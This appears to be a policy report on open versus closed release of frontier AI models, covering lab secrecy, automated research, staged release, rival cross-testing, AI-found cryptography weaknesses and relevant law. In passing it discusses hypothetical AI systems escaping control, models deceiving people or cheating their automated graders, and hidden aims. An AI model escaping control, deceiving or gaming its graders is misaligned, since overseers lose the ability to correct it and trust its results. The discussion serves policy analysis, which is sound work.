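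Other safety information has become scarcer too. In 2025 Google published its detailed report on Gemini 2.5 Pro months after the full release, Meta published a thin one for Llama 4, and OpenAI declined to publish one for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). In October 2026 Reuters found that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish because they feared for their trade secrets, according to Stan's *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (2026).

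*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025) scored AI companies out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may come from new questions and newly included companies, such as xAI and DeepSeek, so it is weak evidence that the companies scored in both years became that much more secretive. Developers of open models scored above the average.

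Paper counts are harder to interpret. The Stanford researcher John Ioannidis and his colleagues found that more than half of 317 AI companies worth over $1 billion each had never led a scientific paper (reported in 许, 2026, *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*). OpenAI received nearly 40% of the citations, yet only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had led five or more papers. The count leaves out blog posts and technical reports, where many companies now announce their work.

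Secrecy may make it harder for laboratories to keep staff. DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left in 2023, but only about two by 2026. The company that compiled the figures suspects that DeepMind's publishing rules contributed. The rules can hardly be the main cause, because Anthropic, which also keeps its best models closed, hired 22 for each one it lost in 2025. Former DeepMind staff also mention better pay elsewhere and pressure to work on products.

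As companies have become less open, they have chosen poorly what to withhold, at least for preventing loss of control. It makes sense that they have withheld recipes that might help a careless rival. But they have also withheld test results and findings about faults, which outsiders need to spot problems early and which would do much less to help a rival catch up.

### When AI does the research

Readers of a research paper used to have to turn its description into a program, find the errors and rerun the experiments themselves. AI agents now do much of this work. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that the best agent tested in early 2025 scored 27% at replicating a subset of the machine-learning papers in one test, while human experts scored 41% on the same subset. In another test, agents have to reproduce published results from the accompanying code. On its hardest tasks, the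 top agent of 2024 scored 21% and a model released in late 2025 scored 78%, after which the people who run the test declared it solved.

Publishing a method now helps competitors more than it did when DeepSeek released R1, because a competitor with a good agent may not need a team of specialists to implement it.

Some published code can also do research itself. In 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, in which AI agents experiment with training a small language model on a single graphics chip. *Applying an Agentic Coding Tool for Improving Published Algorithm Implementations* (2026) cites autoresearch and describes using Anthropic's Claude Code to work on other people's published programs. A frontier laboratory's version would use many agents to run much larger experiments. Anyone with that code and a capable open-weight model could use them to make further discoveries,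 including ones the laboratory had not yet made.

Researchers disagree about how much automating AI research would accelerate progress. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) reviews work by Eth and Davidson, who explore the possibility that software improvements alone could make AI progress keep accelerating, and by Erdil and Barnett, who argue that automating AI research would probably not speed up progress by itself. If Erdil and Barnett are right, published research code is much like any other useful software. But the code may be the most dangerous thing a laboratory could publish if software improvements can keep accelerating progress, even though it contains no weights and could not help anyone make a virus.

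Faster research also shortens every lead. Suppose a leader is six months ahead and everyone starts working twice as fast. The follower now needs only three months to cover the same ground, so the leader can pause for only half as long before the follower catches up. *Against racing to AGI* adds that each generation of AI would be replaced in half the time, leaving researchers less time to use it for safety work.

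Automated research might widen the gap instead. A company with a hundred times as many chips can run roughly a hundred times as many agents on the same published code, so a small laboratory could fall further behind even if it has every program the leader uses. Which effect is larger depends on whether research is held back by a shortage of new ideas or of computing power.

### Does dispersed AI guard against domination?

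Musk's argument that widely shared AI prevents domination holds only if the people who have it also have enough computing power. Training Grok 4 would take a single chip about 16,000 years, so someone with its code would need about 64,000 chips to do it in three months. Only governments and large companies have that many. Even leading laboratories rent computing capacity, and Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on it from Musk's own SpaceX, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026). With published training code, SpaceX could build a frontier model much more easily than a university could.

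Published weights spread power further, because running a model takes far less hardware than training it. Power would still be unequal, because a large company running 100,000 copies of a model could get far more work done than a hospital running one.

Bostrom expected that if everyone had the same algorithms, influence over AI would depend on computing power, and therefore on existing wealth. He thought this would still spread power more widely than secrecy would, since one company is more likely to make a decisive discovery alone than to own most of the world's computers. The SpaceX deal shows that some owners of computing power have become very large, but not what share of the world's total they hold.

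Whether many powerful systems would be safer than a single system depends on what happens when one of them fails. In an invented example, each independently built system has a 5% chance of escaping control.

| Situation | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| One system, whose escape is catastrophic | 5% |
| Ten independent systems, where any one escape is catastrophic | 40% |
| Ten independent systems, where the others can contain an escape unless at least five fail | Under 0.01% |
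| Ten copies of one published model, which all share any fault | 5% |

Musk's argument corresponds to the third row. It works well if the systems differ from one another and the controlled ones can stop the others. If a single escaped system can do irreversible damage before anyone reacts, the second row applies, and each additional developer adds to the danger.

Open release makes it easier for developers to build on the same foundations, as Bostrom warned. The survey compares nine projects that fine-tuned models to reason like R1, including DeepSeek's own. All nine started from versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, and most trained on R1's answers. A hidden fault in Qwen2.5 or R1 could have passed to many of them. Ten companies that each train a closed model from scratch might produce more varied systems, although they would all use much the same internet data.

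The argument in the third row also depends on defence being about as easy as attack. In computer security, attackers currently seem to benefit more from AI than defenders do, and a defence against an engineered disease could take years. Having many AI systems would help most where harm spreads slowly and people can reverse it.

An open-weight model that is a few months old can often help people resist domination by a person or a company. If one firm overcharges customers, censors them or refuses to serve a country, those affected can switch to the open model, and the firm loses much of its hold over them. It is less clear that an old model would help against a company with a secret system that could defeat everyone else's. The public would need a comparable system at that time, and only a developer close to the leader could provide one.

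Musk is now trying to be that developer. *Not 'Used to Losing'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that he told staff in August 2026 that xAI had "fallen behind". *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he argued in the same month that his company needed to build powerful AI before others did. A strong competitor limits the leader's power, but it also puts pressure on the leader to cut its precautions. If the competitor keeps its best model closed, the public faces the risk from that pressure without getting access to the model.

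## Releasing part of a system, or releasing it later

A developer that keeps its best model closed can still publish other parts of the system, show the model to selected outsiders, or publish it once it is no longer the best. In 2023, Irene Solaiman, who worked on OpenAI's release of the language model GPT-2 and later joined Hugging Face, described six levels of access. They range from a system that nobody outside the company can use to one whose weights, code and data are all public.

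The best argument for partial or delayed release is that people want different things from openness. A programmer who suspects a coding tool of copying files needs the tool's source code. Someone studying how models refuse requests needs the weights of a capable model, but seldom the newest one. A hospital wants a model that nobody can take away, and last year's may be good enough. If a developer can meet most of these needs while withholding only the most dangerous capabilities, it gives up little by waiting.

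This case is weakest on Musk's original worry in 2015, that a company with advanced AI would have power over everyone else, because nearly every middle option leaves the newest weights with the company that trained them.

### Publishing the tools or the safety research

When a developer publishes its agent harness but not its weights, users can check what the software does on their own machines and connect it to another model, as Grok Build's users now can. The model's owner still sets its price, decides who may use it and controls what happens on its servers. Attackers can also attach the harness to someone else's open-weight model, as they have done with the security-testing harnesses that worry Britain's NCSC. This option therefore works best for a harness that does ordinary work and worst for one that makes a model much better at hacking.

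A developer could instead publish safety research and withhold methods that make models more capable. All other developers, including careless ones, could then use the safety techniques without getting much help in catching up. But outsiders cannot tell from the research whether the developer applies a technique to its own products, and they may be unable to repeat the experiments without the model.

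The line between the two kinds of research is also hard to draw. Preventing a model from cheating its automated graders is safety work, but it also lets the developer train longer against the same graders and get a more capable model. A test for dangerous biology knowledge could show a novice which steps matter. A company that draws the line itself can call a commercially valuable result dangerous, or publish a capability method as safety research.

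### Staged release

GPT-2 is the best-known example of releasing a model in steps. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters, because it feared that people would use the largest to mass-produce misleading text. It released the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November.

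OpenAI and its partners used the nine months to study the risk. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from each version out of ten. The 774-million-parameter version scored 6.72 and the largest 6.91, so the last increase in size seemed to add little credibility. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

In August, before the delay ended, two recent graduates of Brown University published their own model, the same size as OpenAI's largest. They had trained it with about $50,000 worth of computing, and OpenAI's paper contained enough detail for them to do it. A developer that withholds weights but publishes the method can expect such copies whenever the training run is cheap, though copying a 2026 frontier model would cost vastly more.

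GPT-2 is weak evidence that staging prevents harm, because the model turned out not to be very dangerous. Its staged release does show that each step can produce information about the next. This is useful only if the developer has decided what would make it stop, and if misuse becomes visible quickly enough. Several months without an incident would be very weak evidence that a model won't be used to develop biological weapons.

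Closed models can also be released in stages. In September 2026 OpenAI said it would soon release its Astra model broadly but at first limit its strongest hacking capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI had found that the model reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI could reverse each of these steps by changing what its servers allow, but it could not undo any step of GPT-2's release.

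### Letting researchers into a closed model

Outside researchers can study a closed model thoroughly if the developer lets them work with its weights, or with tools for examining its internal activity, on the developer's own computers. This preserves much of the value of outside scrutiny without giving the model to criminals or competitors. In the Anthropic experiment on hidden aims, the three teams that succeeded had this sort of access, and Anthropic did not have to publish anything.

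The arrangement can fail when the company controls who gets in and what they may say afterwards. According to Stan, in the negotiations that Reuters uncovered in October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI worried most that reviewers working inside the companies might carry secrets to a rival. The ideas under discussion included having company staff watch the reviewers and barring reviewers from working at two laboratories at once.

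Anthropic and OpenAI had promised reviewers independence only weeks earlier. Anthropic told Reuters that experienced partners choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that firms new to its models need its approval before they publish. OpenAI said it did not want to approve entire reports. It normally removes confidential material, and reviewers may tell readers about any large cuts.

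OpenAI's arrangement is better for readers, since they at least learn that something is missing. A review that the company can approve is still useful for finding faults, because the company hears about them either way, but it is much less useful for convincing a sceptic. Researcher access also doesn't help a business that fears losing the model, or a public that fears the company.

### Waiting a year: the case of Grok 2.5

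xAI launched Grok 2 in August 2024 and published the weights a year later under the name Grok 2.5. Beebom's *Elon Musk Open-Sources Grok 2.5; Pledges Grok 3 Release in Six Months* (2025) observed that Chinese models, including Qwen 3, DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, already led the field of open models, and with better licences. The gap shows up on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry on which guessing would score 25%. The scores are the developers' own.

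| Model | Weights published | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 59% |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 75% |
| Qwen 3 (largest version, July update) | July 2025 | 78% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 2025 | 75%, or 80% when it reasons step by step |
| Grok 2.5 | August 2025 | 56% (Grok 2 at its launch) |

The published Grok may have been a little better than the version xAI tested at launch, and the developers did not all run the test the same way. Neither difference could plausibly explain a gap of about 20 percentage points. Someone who wanted help with a dangerous task in August 2025 would have had no reason to choose Grok 2.5.

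Publishing a model adds at most the difference between its ability and that of the best model people can already download. If the published model is less capable, it adds nothing. The difference shrinks as other developers release better open models, and once those have passed an old model, publishing it adds little or no capability.

The rule also shows how long a release is worth delaying. DeepSeek V3 matched Grok 2 on this test about four months after Grok 2's launch. xAI then kept Grok 2's weights private for eight more months, which deprived users and researchers of them without protecting anyone from misuse. The lags measured in 2026 were roughly three to eight months, so for most models the risk of misuse alone would not justify a year's delay.

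Releasing a model later preserves some benefits of openness better than others. Researchers can still compare the old model with its successors, and users can rely on having it permanently. But a delayed release helps competition much less, and it does almost nothing to balance the power of whoever owns the current frontier model.

The rule breaks down in several situations:

- An old model may trail on general tests but lead in one dangerous skill. The comparison has to cover each skill separately, including cheap operation, since a weaker model that runs on a laptop can reach people who could never run Kimi K2.
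- Newer open models may know less about some dangerous subjects because their developers removed documents on viruses from the training data. An older model trained without that filter could then add something in biology despite a lower overall score.
- Training code does not age at the same speed as weights. If a company still uses most of its old code, publishing it would give competitors current methods.
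- Somebody has to go first. If every developer waited for another's open model to overtake its own, none would publish anything, and *b* would stop rising. The rule lets cautious developers follow bolder ones, but it cannot tell the boldest whether to publish.

That last weakness matters most in practice. A government that stopped Chinese and American developers from publishing strong new models would also make it riskier to publish old ones, because the best open model available would be no more capable than before.

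### Musk's proposal that rivals test one another

In July 2026 Musk suggested that leading companies give competitors a week or two of early access to new models, so that "competitors can keep each other honest", Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. The government would step in only if a company flagged a problem and the developer did nothing about it. Musk doubted that an official without deep technical knowledge could judge whether a model was ready.

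Musk developed the idea at the All-In Summit, a technology conference, in September. Every leading developer has its own safety tests, which check, for example, whether a model will help make biological weapons or deliberately deceive people. Under his proposal, each developer would run its tests on the others' models. Aristegui Noticias' *Elon Musk llama a los gigantes de la IA a probar mutuamente* (2026) says he wanted to include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, his own company and three or four leading Chinese developers.

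*想要AI更安全 先让对手来“挑刺”* (李, 2026) describes a plan in which developers would give rivals access over the internet before release. If a developer ignored a rival's warning, the rival could publicly call the release unsafe. Musk thought fear of lawsuits would make companies heed these warnings. If a company ignored one, he said, "the liability in that case would be enormous".

OpenAI and Anthropic had already tried something similar in 2025, on models that were public at the time. OpenAI tested two Claude models and Anthropic tested four of OpenAI's. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 better aligned than its own models, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more vulnerable in simulated misuse. Anthropic was willing to publish the o3 result, so it was evidently not using the exercise only to embarrass a competitor.

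The two companies nearly made the arrangement formal in 2026, as The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported. Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试* reports that the contract would have been legally binding and would have barred each side from keeping the other's data, but would have covered only models already on sale. The companies dropped the deal for reasons that are not public.

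*OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, welcomed Musk's version and called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months". *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Altman had hinted at a safety pact two days before Musk spoke. On 15 September OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. Those talks had begun before the summit, and Lehane did not say that they covered tests of unreleased models.

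Companies have reasons to hesitate before letting rivals test their models. A tester learns where a competitor's model is weak, and could use its answers to train a model of its own. Musk has admitted "partly" to this practice, known as distillation. Ehsan adds that the first company to join creates written evidence of its own risks, while one that stays out does not. That is a good argument for making the tests compulsory. Another is the danger that two dominant companies approve each other's models and use the certificates to keep smaller companies out.

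Cooperation also carries a legal risk. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in September for allegedly agreeing to slow AI development, and based their complaint on the companies' public statements. Joint safety tests are different from an agreement to slow down, but a cautious lawyer might still advise against them.

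Testing by rivals otherwise differs almost entirely from publication. The public gets at most a warning, while the weights stay with the developer, which can fix a fault before anyone else has a copy. Like the text-only team in Anthropic's experiment, the testers may miss faults that people can find only by examining a model's internal activity. The arrangement also leaves power with the few companies that take part. Musk's two positions are still compatible. A developer that intends to publish its model has the most to gain from a rival's test beforehand, because it cannot recall the weights afterwards.

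### The cryptography weaknesses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic faced a different version of the problem when unreleased models found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet. The danger was in publishing the mathematics, which a person could use without the model.

Anthropic (2026) published the two companies' joint statement on 5 December. Researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses that had always existed. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings, and decided not to publish their methods or say exactly when they found the weaknesses. They said the public was in no immediate danger and that the weaknesses did not affect "post-quantum" cryptography, the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half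 of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

By then the public had spent a week guessing. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) recounts that on 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking agency, urged everyone to upgrade sooner and cited private disclosures from AI companies. In a separate statement that day, the NSA and two other government offices said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged, and even security experts struggled to judge how serious the problem was. Partial disclosure can cause alarm because outsiders cannot check it.

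Accounts differ on whether the government also tried to stop the research. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause this line of work, partly because it feared China would steal it, and that it was unclear whether all of them did. The NSA disputes reports that it requested a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

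Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer and Turing Award winner, argued in Fortune on 4 December for careful disclosure but against slowing the research. She thought nobody could assume that such discoveries would stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Two companies found weaknesses independently, which supports her view. If two teams can do this within months, a third probably can too, and stopping the first two would mainly delay the warning.

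Her position separates the decision to look for a flaw from the decision to publish how it works, though people often treat them as one. Anthropic had decided differently about publication in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks that AI had found on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use, so publishing them helped cryptographers and endangered nobody. The weaknesses announced in December, however, affect cryptography that people rely on.

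Secrecy of this kind is useful only while defenders are moving to something safer. Security researchers often press a software company to fix a flaw by giving it a fixed period, commonly 90 days, before they publish. OpenAI and Anthropic have set no such deadline, and replacing cryptography across the internet takes years. If open-weight models keep trailing closed ones by months, an open-weight model capable of similar mathematics could appear before many organisations have finished upgrading. Attackers can also record encrypted messages today and read them later, and upgrading afterwards won't protect those messages.

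### What the law requires

No major jurisdiction has a blanket ban on publishing the weights of frontier models. The European Union and California impose duties on developers of very large models, and most of these duties still apply when a model is released openly.

#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places fewer duties on providers of open models, as long as the models are not too powerful. The provider of a general-purpose model must normally write technical documentation for regulators and give information to businesses that build on the model. It does not have to do either if it publishes the weights, the architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence. It must still have a policy for obeying copyright law and publish a summary of its training data.

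That exemption does not apply to a model with "systemic risk". The law presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can designate smaller models too. The provider must test the model (including by attacking it), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Training Grok 4 took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about 50 times the threshold.

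The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025, such as Grok 3, have until August 2027 to comply. Even a smaller model would not qualify for the exemption under a licence like Grok 2.5's, because the Commission's guidelines exclude licences that restrict how people may use a model.

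The EU's voluntary code of practice contains a version of the delay rule. Signatories don't have to protect a model's weights against theft if the model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This exemption is in the safety and security chapter, which xAI signed in 2025.

#### The United States

Federal policy has favoured open weights. An export rule from the last days of the Biden administration would have controlled the weights of the most capable closed models but exempted published ones. The Trump administration dropped that rule in May 2025, and its AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged developers to publish their weights.

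Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 asking companies to voluntarily let officials examine models before release. Palazzolo and Efrati's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Quietly Teaming Up in Washington* adds that the two companies lobbied for the resulting framework to also cover competitors such as Meta and SpaceXAI. On 2 August, Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) described the voluntary framework as nearly complete.

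Calling the process "voluntary" may understate the pressure on companies. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and compares the process to a secret regulatory regime. If that is right, the administration could veto a company's plan to publish frontier weights without any statute providing for it. Caputo and colleagues also quote the intelligence director, Jay Clayton, reminding companies of commitments they made in a "White House Accord".

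Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) lists several bills that Congress was considering in September. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a federal framework for governing AI. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were preparing a bill on catastrophic risks. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff wanted a narrow exception to antitrust law so that AI companies could share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to take their data. That exception would make Musk's cross-testing easier, and supporters had added it to the annual defence bill. Trump had dismissed fears about AI's existential risks as "a hoax", and the chances of any of the bills passing in 2026 looked slim.

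California has the most specific American rules. Its law SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and has no exemption for open weights. A developer must publish a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions by the time it releases such a model. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summarise its assessment of catastrophic risks, those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They do not need the state's approval to release a model.

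#### China

China's government has encouraged open release. Its July 2025 action plan for global AI governance supported open-source communities, as did a national plan the following month for spreading AI through the economy. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to register and assess services they offer to the Chinese public, but exempt development that involves no such service. A Chinese developer can therefore publish weights abroad more easily than it can offer a chatbot in China.

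A government-backed safety framework of September 2025 warned that open models can pass their flaws on to products built from them and make it easier for criminals to train harmful models. Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026 suggests that such warnings have not led to a general ban on open models.

#### What a publisher of frontier weights would have to do

Suppose SpaceXAI published the weights of a new model trained on the scale of Grok 4 and offered it worldwide.

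| Where | Binding duties | Does open release reduce them? |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Documentation, copyright policy and data summary; testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | No, because the model exceeds the systemic-risk threshold |
| California | Safety framework, release report, summary of catastrophic risks and incident reports | No |
| US federal government | No general duty to obtain approval; voluntary review before release | No formal difference |
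| China | Registration and assessment if it offers a public service there | Yes, if it only publishes the weights |

The European duty to reduce systemic risk would probably be the hardest of these to meet, because it continues after release. SpaceXAI could not add safeguards to copies that people had already downloaded, so it would have to do nearly all of this work beforehand. The Commission may also ask a provider to withdraw or recall a model, which SpaceXAI could not fully do.
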